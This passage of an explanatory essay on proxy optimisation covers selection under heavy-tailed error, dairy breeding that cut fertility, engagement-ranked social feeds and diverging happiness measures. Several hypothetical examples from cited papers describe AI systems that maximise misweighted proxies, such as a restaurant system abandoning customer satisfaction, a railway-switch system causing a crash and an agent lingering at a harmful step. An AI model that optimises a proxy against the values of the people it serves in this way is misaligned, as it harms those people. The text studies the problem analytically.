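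| Type of error | Average value under ever harder selection |
|---|---|
| Normal | rises to the maximum |
| Laplace, with tails that shrink exponentially | levels off between the average and the maximum |
| Heavy-tailed | returns to the average |

The middle case resembles El-Mhamdi and Hoang's example of a goal that stops improving, where the error also has an exponential tail.

A higher correlation between the measure and value doesn't change which row of the table applies. In simulations that picked the best of up to 512 candidates, value under heavy-tailed error fell later and less steeply when the correlation was higher. When the tail was only slightly heavier than that of a normal distribution, value was still rising at 512, even though the theorem guarantees that it eventually falls. So even if value has only risen so far, it may not keep rising.

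The assumption of independence is probably more fragile than the assumption about tails. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error is always light-tailed and averages zero at every level of value. Value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Items within one standard deviation of the average have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other items have no error. About one in 130 of the mediocre items near the average scores above 5, but only about one item in 3.5 million has a value above 5, so almost everything with a very high score is mediocre.

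Selection can do worse than a random pick if the worst items have the most variable errors, as Gui and colleagues show for normal errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which average value falls without limit, although the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of value. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's harmful example, a thinner tail makes the goal fall faster. So light tails don't guarantee safety when errors depend on value.

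### Breeding dairy cows for milk

Choosing the tallest person from a crowd doesn't make anyone taller, whereas breeders select again in every generation, so the whole population changes and any effect on a second trait accumulates.

American Holstein cows gave 6,309 kg of milk a year in 1964 and 11,324 kg in 2004, an increase of 79 per cent. Over the same period, the time they took to conceive grew by about 30 days, according to *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019). Nobody was trying to reduce fertility, but it had no official genetic rating until 2003.

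The best evidence that breeding caused the decline comes from the University of Minnesota, which has kept a line of Holsteins without selection since 1964. A second line, selected for high milk yield, lived under the same management. Milk yield rose and fertility fell in the selected line, much as they did nationally, while neither changed in the unselected line. This is only one university's herd, but feed and housing are unlikely to explain the difference because they were the same for both lines.

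Ma and colleagues also compared the animals' DNA and found that selection had affected roughly 40 per cent of the genetic markers they examined. The affected regions included 198 genes with known roles in fertility, and in those regions the variants that raised milk yield were especially likely to lower fertility.

Geneticists predict side effects like this with the *correlated-response formula*. For selection on milk yield, the change in fertility per generation is:

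i × h(milk) × h(fertility) × r(genetic) × σ(fertility)

The formula applies regression to the mean in several steps:

1. The chosen parents are i standard deviations above average in milk yield.
2. Some of that advantage comes from feed, health or luck, which calves don't inherit. The parents' genetic merit for milk is therefore only h(milk) × i standard deviations above average. Here h is the square root of *heritability*, the share of a trait's variation that comes from inherited differences.
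3. Multiplying by the genetic correlation between the traits, r(genetic), gives the parents' expected genetic merit for fertility.
4. Multiplying by h(fertility) and by σ(fertility), the standard deviation of fertility, converts this into a change in the fertility that farmers observe.

*Genomic selection and reproductive efficiency in dairy cattle* gives a heritability of 4 per cent for fertility and a genetic correlation of about 0.35 between milk yield and days open, the time from calving to the next pregnancy. More days open means lower fertility, so the genetic correlation between milk yield and fertility is about −0.35. If the heritability of milk yield is 30 per cent and the parents are one standard deviation above average for milk yield, then each generation milk yield rises by 0.3 standard deviations and fertility falls by about 0.04.

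A fall of 0.04 would be easy to miss in one generation, but it adds up over decades. The size of the fall is uncertain because estimates of the correlation vary. *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production* gives a 2014 figure of only −0.18 for the genetic correlation between fertility and protein yield, a related production trait.

Unlike height and basketball ability, milk yield and fertility are negatively correlated. Every round of selection for milk therefore makes fertility worse, which is strong divergence.

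### How fertility recovered

Breeders still have plenty of room to improve both milk and fertility when the genetic correlation between them is −0.35. If genetic merit follows a normal distribution, about 19 per cent of animals are above average for both traits, compared with 25 per cent if the traits were unrelated. Breeders can choose from these animals, but only if they consider fertility as well as milk.

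For a long time, the main American breeding index focused on production. In 1994 it added productive life, a measure of longevity. This helped fertility indirectly, because fertile cows tend to stay in the herd longer. In 2003 it added daughter pregnancy rate, which predicts how many of a bull's non-pregnant daughters will become pregnant in each 21-day period. Ag Proud's *Genetic tools have reversed cow fertility decline* reports that the fall in fertility slowed in the mid-1990s and began to reverse in the early 2000s.

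Observed fertility has improved faster than genetic merit since 2000, so breeding can't explain all of the improvement. *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds* attributes the faster improvement partly to better management, including programmes that time insemination more precisely. Scandinavian breeders have included fertility and health in their index for decades, and *Genetic control of reproduction in dairy cows under grazing conditions* reports that several measures of fertility stayed roughly constant in Norwegian Red cattle between 1985 and 2005, while fertility declined globally.

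The effects of genes and management are also difficult to separate in national records. The Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding (2015), which runs the official American evaluations, reported that days open had increased by 37 days in Holsteins between 1960 and 2000, and that about 75 per cent of the increase was due to genetics. In 2026 the Council revised its model for daughter pregnancy rate, and the estimated genetic trend changed from flat or declining to rising.

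The Council's guide to *Daughter Pregnancy Rate (DPR)* (2026) explains that the old model hadn't fully accounted for changes in herd management over the past 20 to 25 years. It assumed that every farmer waited the same time after calving before trying to breed a cow again. If farmers choose to wait longer, their cows become pregnant later for reasons unrelated to genes. The revision mostly concerns the years after the main decline, but it is a reason to treat the 75 per cent figure with some caution. This problem is less likely to affect the Minnesota comparison because both lines were managed the same way.

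The overall index has kept improving as other traits have been added. *Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle*, by Wiggans and Carrillo (2022), reports that the average index value of newly marketed Holstein bulls rose by $13 a year from 2000 to 2004, $40 a year from 2005 to 2009, and $85 a year from 2011. Much of the acceleration came from DNA testing, which lets breeders choose bulls at a much younger age.

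The index is in dollars because it weights each trait by its expected effect on a farm's profit. Daughter pregnancy rate has 2.1 per cent of the weight in the main index, Net Merit, but 5.6 per cent in the version for grazing herds. So farmers who all want profit can still disagree about which bull is best.

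## A news feed ranked by engagement: limited resources spent on part of what people value

Dairy breeders could start to protect fertility once they had a rating for it. A social media company has a harder problem, because it can count clicks and viewing time but can't easily measure whether its feed is good for its readers. Most platforms therefore choose posts largely by predicted *engagement*, meaning clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent.

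### A feed with four components

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a simplified feed whose overall value is the sum of four components: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. User attention and screen space are limited, which the paper represents by capping the sum of the squares of the four components at 100. As with the invented game studio's budget, each further point of a component uses up more of the limit than the last.

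The best possible feed has 5 of each component, for an overall value of 20. The table shows where the platform ends up if its proxy is the sum of only some components and no component can fall below zero.

| Components in the proxy | Final level of each | Final level of the others | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 0 | 17.3 |
| 4 | 5 | – | 20 |

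Whether the platform has made its feed worse depends on where the feed started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell imagine a feed that begins in chronological or random order, with plenty of diversity and well-being. It might have 6 each of diversity and well-being, and 2 each of ad revenue and engagement quality. That uses 80 of the 100 units and gives an overall value of 16.

The platform then maximises ad revenue plus engagement quality, which are easier to measure. For the next table, we assume that it uses up the 20 spare units first, then takes equally from diversity and well-being.

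| Ad revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| 3.7 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Overall value rises to its maximum and then falls below its starting value. The last step is especially wasteful because it adds only about 0.14 to the proxy and removes 2 points of diversity and well-being. With a three-component proxy, the platform would have ended at 17.3, still better than 16.

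### Why the other components fall to their floors

In this model, every component that the proxy leaves out ends at its *floor*, the lowest level it can reach. If the platform settled on a feed with diversity above its floor, it could still cut diversity slightly and use the freed attention and screen space to raise ad revenue. The proxy score would rise because it doesn't include diversity, so the original feed wasn't the highest-scoring one. The same reasoning applies to every other component outside the proxy.

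This proof assumes that more of any component always uses more resources, that small changes in the components have small effects on resource use, and that the proxy always rises with whatever it counts. Because it assumes nothing about overall value, Neth points out that it also covers a proxy that nobody values for its own sake. A university department might count papers when it cares about their significance. If both take time, maximising the number of papers reduces significance to its minimum, even if the two were previously correlated. Neth offers this as one explanation of why correlations disappear when a proxy is optimised.

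Letting a component fall to its minimum isn't always bad. In another of Neth's examples, two components require the same resources per unit, 5 units of resources are available, and one component is worth twice as much as the other. The best plan is to put everything into the more valuable component, so someone whose proxy counts only that component loses nothing.

### How bad the result can get

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem, which concerns cases where maximising a proxy does unlimited damage, relies on a condition called *compactness*. The condition applies to the set of all states that are within the resource limit and have at least a given level of overall value, ignoring the floors. For every such level, this set must include its own boundary and have a finite extent in every direction. Pushing a component far enough up or down therefore always leads to a state that exceeds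 the resource limit or is worse than the given level.

By the theorem, compactness holds exactly when optimising every incomplete proxy can do unlimited harm, given a low enough floor. For any level of overall value, say −100, and any component outside the proxy, that component's floor can be set low enough that full optimisation ends at or below that level.

Compactness guarantees that, among the feasible states worth at least −100, one has the highest proxy score. Any feasible state with a higher proxy score must therefore be worth less than −100. The platform can move from the highest-scoring state to one of these by cutting a left-out component a little further and using the freed resources to raise the proxy, as long as the floor allows the cut.

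Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's feed doesn't quite meet the conditions of this theorem, although they write that it does. The theorem assumes that cutting a component always frees resources. The feed's resource use depends on the square of each component, so this assumption fails below zero, where a well-being of −5 uses as many resources as a well-being of 5. A platform that wants ad revenue therefore has no reason to push well-being below zero, however low the floor is. With the proxies in the first table, overall value never ends below 10.

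Neth's example of happiness and beauty avoids this problem. Producing x units of happiness and y units of beauty uses 2^x + 2^y units of resources, and society has 20. Cutting y always frees some resources, though the amount soon becomes tiny. If beauty can't fall below 0, maximising happiness gives x = 4.25 and y = 0. If it can fall to −10, the result is x = 4.32 and y = −10, for a total of −5.68. Lowering the floor therefore adds 0.07 units of happiness and removes 10 units of beauty.

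### When a proxy makes things worse than they were

Neth argues that compactness is too weak a condition to explain why proxies fail. In his example, which satisfies compactness, a society that starts with 2 units each of happiness and beauty ends up slightly better off, because beauty can't fall below a floor of zero. The theorem shows only that the outcome would be terrible if the floor were low enough, and perhaps it isn't.

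Compactness is also too strong a condition, because it rules out any measure of value with a lower limit. Suppose we pass the total of happiness and beauty through an S-shaped curve that squeezes it between 0 and 1. Every state keeps its place in the ranking, so maximising happiness does the same kind of harm as before. Yet compactness now fails, because every feasible state is worth at least 0, and happiness and beauty can fall without limit across the feasible states. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem is about unlimited harm, so it had to exclude cases where harm has a limit, but people who worry about proxies usually worry about ordinary harm as well.

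Neth proposes two conditions instead, both of which take the floors as they are:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every feasible state with the highest overall value, at least one component outside the proxy is above its floor.
- **Actual Balance:** some component outside the proxy is above its floor at the start, and every feasible state with that component at its floor is worse than the start.

Maximising the proxy reduces every component it leaves out to its minimum. If Minimal Balance holds, the result is therefore not the best available, and if Actual Balance holds, it is worse than doing nothing. Happiness and beauty satisfy Minimal Balance wherever society starts, because the best state includes some beauty. They satisfy Actual Balance if society starts with 3 units of each, but not if it starts with 2. Neither condition requires overall value to have an exact numerical scale.

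Neth defends Actual Balance by arguing that the world is already fairly well rounded. A department might gain by publishing more papers that are each slightly less significant, but no number of worthless papers would make up for losing significance altogether. This seems right for institutions that work reasonably well. It is less convincing where the status quo is poor, which is often where people most want to optimise something.

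Actual Balance is also stricter than it needs to be. In the feed whose overall value starts at 16, the platform could let well-being fall to zero and still reach 17.3 by spreading its resources over the other three components. The same is true of diversity, so the condition fails. But maximising only ad revenue and engagement quality lowers overall value to 14.1. It would be enough to require that the feed is worse than at the start whenever all the left-out components are at their floors, because maximising this proxy pushes them all there.

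Neth measures the damage in two ways. *Ideal proxy loss* is the difference in value between the best feasible state and the state that maximises the proxy. *Actual proxy loss* replaces the best feasible state with the starting state. For happiness and beauty, the ideal loss is about 2.4. The actual loss is about 1.75 from a start of 3 units each, and −0.25 (a small gain) from a start of 2 units each. If measuring beauty properly would use up less than 2.4 units of value, society should measure it and maximise the true total. If measurement would use up more than that, the crude proxy is the better choice.

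### Changing the proxy and stopping early

One way to avoid the damage is to hold the left-out components where they are. In the feed that starts at 16, the platform would keep diversity and well-being at 6 and spend only its spare resources. The total would rise to 19.5, very close to the best possible. But it's difficult to hold something constant without measuring it, and the platform used a proxy because measurement was difficult.

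Another option is to keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of a component as the overall value gained for each extra unit of resources spent on it. In the feed, a component at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s), so extra resources add value seven times as fast for a component at level 1 as for one at level 7. At each step, the platform puts the most and the least sensitive components into the proxy, weights them correctly, and holds the rest constant. This moves resources from the least sensitive component to the most sensitive one. Under the paper's assumptions, which include compactness, the process leads to the best feasible state.

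Neth objects that this assumes away the original difficulty. Different components enter the proxy at different times, so the platform must be able to measure all of them. It must also know their sensitivities, which requires measuring overall value.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell have a less demanding version, in which the proxy contains only the most sensitive components and the others can fall. If the system never wastes resources, small changes from the starting point that raise the proxy are real gains. If it can waste resources, there is no such guarantee. The system could ruin a feed's diversity for a tiny increase in revenue, and the only safe policy would be to switch it off immediately.

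Stopping early needs less information. The platform optimises the best proxy it has, stops when overall value starts to fall, and looks for a better proxy. In the second table, it would stop at a total of 20. Neth thinks this is a plausible remedy for public policy, although it doesn't guarantee an improvement, because overall value may fall from the first step. For example, pushing for revenue can only lower the overall value of a feed that already has 5 of everything.

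The platform still has to notice that things are getting worse, and some harms take years to show. It also has to work out the cause. If users become unhappier during an election campaign, for example, the new ranking might not be the cause, or might even be helping.

Using several proxies at once is another partial remedy, since a component is harder to neglect if at least one measure tracks it. This doesn't help with components nobody can measure. The theorems describe only where optimisation ends, not how quickly it gets there, so a platform that makes modest changes to its ranking may never come close to the bottom row of the table.

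### Every component, with the wrong trade-offs

Even if a feed measures everything people value, its designers must still decide how much each component counts. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that rise with every component people care about but trade those components off at the wrong rates.

Their example is an AI system that runs a restaurant, buying the ingredients and preparing the food. It has accurate figures for the number of meals served and for customer satisfaction. With a fixed budget, better ingredients mean fewer meals. The owners hoped for a sensible compromise, but the system might serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely. Its proxy would still give satisfaction positive weight, but too little to make up for the lost meals.

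Cross and colleagues prove that when the components have limits, every point on the frontier can be reached by optimising some proxy of this kind. The worst possible outcome is therefore the frontier point that people like least. For the four-component feed, that point has 10 for one component and 0 for the others. Its overall value is 10, the same as when the proxy leaves out three components entirely.

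Milder mistakes usually do less harm in the feed. Suppose the proxy is a weighted sum of all four components that counts ad revenue too heavily:

| Weight on ad revenue, compared with each other component | Overall value |
|---|---|
| Equal | 20 |
| 2 times | 18.9 |
| 3 times | 17.3 |
| 10 times | 12.8 |

Tripling the weight on ad revenue does as much damage as leaving out one component. The damage grows gradually because the feed's frontier is curved, so each further point of ad revenue means giving up more of the other components than the last. If the restaurant could always swap one meal for one point of satisfaction, its frontier would be a straight line, and even slightly overweighting meals would lead it to abandon satisfaction.

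*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example of this kind of sensitivity. An AI system can reach a valuable goal only by passing through an unpleasant step, and after each success it has to wait a long time before it can try again. Suppose the goal is worth 20, the step is worth −1 and the wait lasts 100 turns on average. Repeating this cycle earns about 0.19 per turn. If the proxy value of the step is mistakenly set to 1, the system scores higher on the proxy by staying at that step forever. Its true result is then −1 per turn, the worst of any policy. The error is small compared with the value of the goal, but the system can't reach the goal often enough to outweigh it.

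A proxy can also be dangerous when it mostly agrees with people's own judgements. In another of Cross and colleagues' examples, an AI system sets the switches at a railway junction, where two approaching trains can each go straight or turn. People value the four outcomes at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. A proxy that agrees exactly on the first three but gives the crash a 1 is right 75 per cent of the time, and maximising it causes the crash. With more switches, the number of outcomes grows exponentially, so a proxy can be right about nearly all of them and still give the worst one the highest score. For outcomes that vary continuously, Cross and colleagues show that a harmful proxy exists however strict the test of agreement is, because it can match people's values closely almost everywhere and still have a very narrow spike at the worst outcome.

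These theorems show that harmful proxies exist, but not how likely anyone is to end up with one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, and they expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned with people's values. Estimating the risk would require knowing how often a training process produces each kind of proxy. The restaurant example is probably more worrying in practice, because people often give things the wrong weight, while a narrow spike at the worst outcome takes some contriving.

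### What engagement ranking does on real platforms

A platform ranking a real feed selects from posts that already exist and also reallocates space and attention, since each post it shows takes some from another.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested Twitter's ranking on 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets shuffled together and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

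The table gives the difference between the engagement timeline and the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
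| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

Twitter's internal experiments had already found that the engagement algorithm makes people spend more time on the platform. Across all tweets, the feed also got better at giving users what they said they wanted, but only slightly, which is weak divergence. For political tweets, it got worse at this, which is strong divergence.

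Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by what that person said they wanted. This timeline was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost all of the drop in partisanship came from showing fewer tweets from the other political side. It showed less hostility towards the reader's own side and about as much towards the other side. What users say they want is therefore also a proxy, and can leave out something that matters to the wider community. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply and readers did not see more from their own side.

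The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall, and a real platform has far more than 20 tweets to choose from. Answering questions about each tweet is also quite different from scrolling past it.

Meta, which owns Facebook, has found a similar gap between engagement and what users say they want. Its *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes surveys that asked people how well a video matched their interests. When Meta's earlier methods identified a video as a good match, they were right only 48.3 per cent of the time. Meta then built a model from the survey answers. Doing so might not conflict with its business interests, since Milli and colleagues report that experts from several platforms agreed that using surveys in ranking can help retain users.

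Comparing two timelines on one day may understate the effect of ranking, because people learn what kind of post does well. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that this gradually changes the posts available to everyone. If so, the chronological timeline in Milli and colleagues' study already contained tweets written to rank well. Ranking would then have gone from selecting among existing posts to reallocating writers' effort towards whatever it rewards.

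### Replies, likes and a change of proxy

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) suggest that the weights given to different kinds of engagement are part of the cause. In autumn 2024 they studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter), comparing each user's ranking of 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition, with the values expressed in posts.

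Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. But the values the algorithm favoured when ranking those posts had a slight negative correlation with users' own, at −0.15. This correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, and in a repeat of the study the Republican figure was slightly positive. Even with a negative correlation, a ranked feed could match a user's values overall, but less well than the posts it was drawn from.

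Likes and reposts fitted people's values fairly well, but replies didn't, perhaps because people often reply in order to argue. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of engagement, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. This would be a real case of a proxy with the wrong trade-offs, but the evidence for the explanation is fairly thin because the data on individual engagement came from only 149 people and nobody changed the weights to see what would happen.

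X may have since done so. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* quotes an August 2026 post by Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product. Bier said that X knew angry replies made people see more infuriating posts, and that in July it had given predicted replies a 15-fold boost when the post came from a friend. This is the remedy of changing the proxy once it starts to fail. Bier claimed the change had cut such posts roughly tenfold, while Engadget's reporter saw no improvement in their own feed, but neither account is a controlled measurement.

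Switching the algorithm off may not undo its effects. In a 2023 experiment on X, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned participants to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Nearly 5,000 Americans took part, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). People who moved to the algorithmic feed used X more and adopted more conservative policy priorities. Those who moved to the chronological feed hardly changed. One likely reason, according to a summary by Nature Asia, is that the algorithm led people to follow more conservative activists, and people who later switched it off mostly kept following the same accounts. A change in someone's politics isn't necessarily a loss of value, but the result suggests that a plan to optimise until something goes wrong and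 then return to the old system may fail.

### Whether better feeds cost engagement

The largest experiment on alternative rankings suggests that platforms aren't always on the frontier. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, recruited 9,386 American users of Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 presidential election. A browser extension left the control group's feeds alone and changed everyone else's for up to six months, using one of five methods, such as moving constructive posts up, moving hostile ones down or adding reliable news.

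On average, the new rankings reduced hostility between supporters of different parties by about 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, which is about how much the long-term American trend widens it in two and a half years. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X.

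If X had been on the frontier between engagement and social harmony, no new ranking could have improved both. Stray and colleagues conclude that we can't assume every platform has reached that frontier. The evidence for X is only suggestive, because the extension changed all three feeds at once and the surveys measured each person's overall attitudes. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, so the researchers couldn't change what people saw on their phones.

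Users reported slightly worse experiences with the new rankings, by about 0.04 standard deviations, but the rankings had no detectable effect on their well-being. Most of the decline in experience came from adding news and showing posts that challenged political stereotypes. Moving constructive posts up and hostile ones down reduced political hostility by 0.042 standard deviations without a statistically significant decline in users' experiences, so it may be possible to avoid much of the decline.

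In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) let users of X choose which values to promote in their feeds and which to play down. Across 188 re-ranked feeds, the average correlation between the new order and the old engagement-based order was only 0.06, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. This shows that engagement ranking has little in common with the priorities people state, but not that they would be happier with the new feeds.

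Users also disagree about which kind of feed is better. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports that Americans prefer chronological feeds to algorithmic ones by 46 per cent to 26 per cent, but the heaviest users prefer algorithmic feeds by 44 per cent to 38 per cent. Perhaps some people use social media more because the algorithm suits them better. Heavy users produce a large share of the clicks and viewing time, so a platform that judges its feed by total engagement gives their preferences extra weight.

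## Which country is happiest: one word for several measures

People can disagree about which country is happiest because "happy" covers several things. In *The tails coming apart as metaphor for life*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2018) noticed that the answer depends on the survey question. Scandinavian countries came top when people rated their lives from 0 to 10, and Latin American countries came top when people reported how much positive emotion they felt. African countries came top for how meaningful people found their lives, and Australia looked good on avoiding depression.

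Alexander thinks the word "happiness" must refer to something real, because nobody doubts that a healthy millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain.

### Current rankings

The World Happiness Report ranks countries each year using the *Cantril ladder*. People imagine a ladder with steps from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best, and say which step they are on. The polling company Gallup asks about 1,000 people a year in each country, and the ranking averages three years of answers. The latest ranking, in *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026), covers 147 countries.

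Gallup also asks people about the previous day, including whether they felt well rested and whether they smiled or laughed a lot. It combines the answers into a Positive Experience Index. Spectrum News 13's *Global feelings of positivity return to prepandemic levels, Gallup says* (2024) lists the countries that scored highest, based on almost 146,000 interviews in 2023.

The third source is a survey of 202,898 people in 22 countries, conducted mostly in 2023, which VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Global Flourishing Study*. The survey included the ladder question and many others. Lomas, Koga and colleagues (2026) report each country's average ladder, life satisfaction and happiness scores in *Exploring associations of three evaluative subjective wellbeing measures*, and *Analytic methodology for demographic variation analyses* reports each country's average for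 purpose in life. Neither Finland nor Costa Rica took part.

| Question | Countries covered | Highest averages |
|---|---|---|
| Which step of the ladder are you on? | 147 | Finland, Iceland, Denmark, Costa Rica, Sweden |
| Did you have these positive experiences yesterday? | 142 | Paraguay and Panama, then Guatemala, Mexico, Indonesia |
| How satisfied are you with life as a whole? | 22 | Indonesia, Mexico, Egypt, Poland, Philippines |
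| How happy do you usually feel? | 22 | Indonesia, Mexico, Israel, Poland, Argentina |
| Do you understand your purpose in life? | 22 | Indonesia, Kenya, Philippines, Mexico and Israel |

Alexander's broad pattern has held up fairly well. Paraguay is only 57th on the ladder and Indonesia 87th. Helliwell and colleagues also rank countries by positive emotions, using questions about laughter, enjoyment and doing interesting things. Six of the top ten countries in that ranking are in Latin America.

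His favourite comparison, Finland against Costa Rica, now works less well because Costa Rica has risen from 23rd on the ladder in 2023 to 4th, according to the Wellbeing Research Centre's *World Happiness Report 2026* (2026). Paraguay would now make a better contrast with Finland. Denmark does very well on both kinds of question. It is third on the ladder, and The Asunción Times reports that it came just ahead of Paraguay in Gallup's 2025 report, although 92 per cent of Paraguayans said they had enjoyed the previous day.

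The evidence on depression is thinner. VanderWeele and colleagues list low depression among the relative strengths of Germany and Poland. This means that each country does better on depression than on most other questions, but it doesn't show which country has the least depression.

### How closely the measures agree

The table below shows correlations between the 22 countries' averages. Lomas and colleagues published the income correlations for the first three measures, and we calculated the rest from the published averages.

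| | Satisfaction | Happiness | Purpose | National income per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder | 0.65 | 0.69 | −0.09 | 0.58 |
| Satisfaction | – | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| Happiness | – | – | 0.54 | −0.08 |
| Purpose | – | – | – | −0.73 |

With only 22 countries, these figures are imprecise. The correlation of 0.05 between satisfaction and income, for example, has a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.38 to 0.46.

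The ladder and life satisfaction rank 63 of the 231 possible pairs of countries in opposite orders, even though the two questions sound similar. Sweden scores higher than Indonesia on the ladder (7.20 to 6.97), but Indonesia scores higher on satisfaction (7.99 to 7.09) and happiness (8.04 to 7.03). The ladder and purpose rank 124 pairs in opposite orders, so using one to predict the order on the other would be slightly less accurate than tossing a coin.

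*Global Trends of Mean and Inequality in Multidimensional Wellbeing* combined several aspects of well-being into one score, using data on 1.2 million people in 162 countries. Countries' average scores correlated positively with their ladder averages, but the two measures showed different patterns over time and between regions.

Even the same question can give different results in different surveys. Indonesia averages 6.97 on the ladder in the Global Flourishing Study and 5.62 in the World Happiness Report. This difference is as large as the gap between Finland and Estonia, which is 46th in the world. VanderWeele and colleagues suggest that the time of year and the method of interviewing may explain some of the differences. They also warn against reading their lists of averages as rankings, since people in different countries may understand the questions and scales differently.

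Country averages also differ much less than people within a country do. According to Lomas and colleagues, differences between country averages account for about 10 per cent of the variation in ladder scores and 6 per cent of the variation in happiness, so whether someone is Swedish or Indonesian is a poor predictor of how happy they are.

### Meaning in richer and poorer countries

The five poorest countries in the study (Tanzania, Nigeria, Kenya, India and the Philippines) average 8.3 for purpose, compared with 7.0 for the five richest (the United States, Hong Kong, Sweden, Germany and Australia). On the ladder, the poorer group averages 5.5 and the richer group 6.9.

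Earlier research found a similar pattern. *Perceived meaning of life and satisfaction with life* describes a study by the psychologists Oishi and Diener, in which nations' average sense of meaning correlated at −0.33 with their average life satisfaction. Meaning was also higher in less developed nations, and differences in religiousness statistically accounted for this. One explanation is that people in hard conditions turn to religion, which gives their lives meaning but can't make up for all their other problems. VanderWeele and colleagues also think that declining religion in richer countries may explain much of the pattern.

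Among individuals in the Global Flourishing Study, people with a stronger sense of purpose tend to be more satisfied with their lives (a correlation of 0.42) and to place themselves higher on the ladder (0.34). So a sense of purpose doesn't seem to make people rate their lives lower. The pattern between countries is more likely to arise because something else, such as wealth or religion, affects purpose and satisfaction differently.

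There are several reasons to be cautious about the finding:

- "I understand my purpose in life" is a narrow question. Someone could understand their purpose perfectly well and still find their life rather empty.
- The order changes with the measure. In *Mapping Demographic Variations in Purpose and Meaning Across the World*, Indonesia is still first, but Kenya is eighth instead of second.
- People in some countries may avoid the ends of a 0-to-10 scale. Japan has the lowest score for purpose, at 5.67, and this could be part of the reason. However, VanderWeele and colleagues found that Japan also does badly on yes-or-no questions about well-being.
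- The 22 countries aren't a random sample, and none is in the low-income group.

VanderWeele and colleagues also say they are not claiming that economic growth reduces meaning. A comparison of countries at one time can't show what happens to a country as it gets richer.

### How people learn what "happy" means

Alexander explains the disagreement by the way people learn the word. Many words refer loosely to a group of correlated qualities. "Strong" covers grip strength, arm strength and other kinds, and we can say that a boxer is stronger than an 80-year-old woman without listing each one. The word is less useful for comparing two champions when one has the stronger grip and the other has the stronger arms. As with height and basketball ability, the person who ranks highest on one measure rarely ranks highest on the other.

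A child hears that the millionaire is happy and the prisoner is sad. These examples fit equally well whether happiness means a good life overall or lots of positive emotion, so different children might learn different meanings without noticing. Alexander compares this to training a *classifier*, a program that learns from examples to sort things into categories. When the examples are ambiguous, two classifiers can learn different rules and still sort every example correctly.

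He illustrates this with a graph that plots each country by life evaluation on one axis and positive emotion on the other. Each person's idea of happiness is a line running up towards the top right, and the further along the line a country falls, the happier that person considers it. Mr Red's line leans towards life evaluation, and Ms Green's towards positive emotion.

The lines work much like weightings. The table below uses invented scores. Life evaluation gets 75 per cent of the weight under Red and 25 per cent under Green.

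| | Life evaluation | Positive emotion | Red's rating | Green's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millionaire | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Prisoner | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| North Korea | 2 | 3 | 2.25 | 2.75 |
| Finland | 8 | 6 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Costa Rica | 6 | 9 | 6.75 | 8.25 |

Red and Green agree exactly on how to rate the millionaire and the prisoner, so you couldn't tell from those two examples that they weight the measures differently. They also agree that Finland and Costa Rica are both happier than North Korea. But Red thinks Finland is happier than Costa Rica, and Green thinks the opposite.

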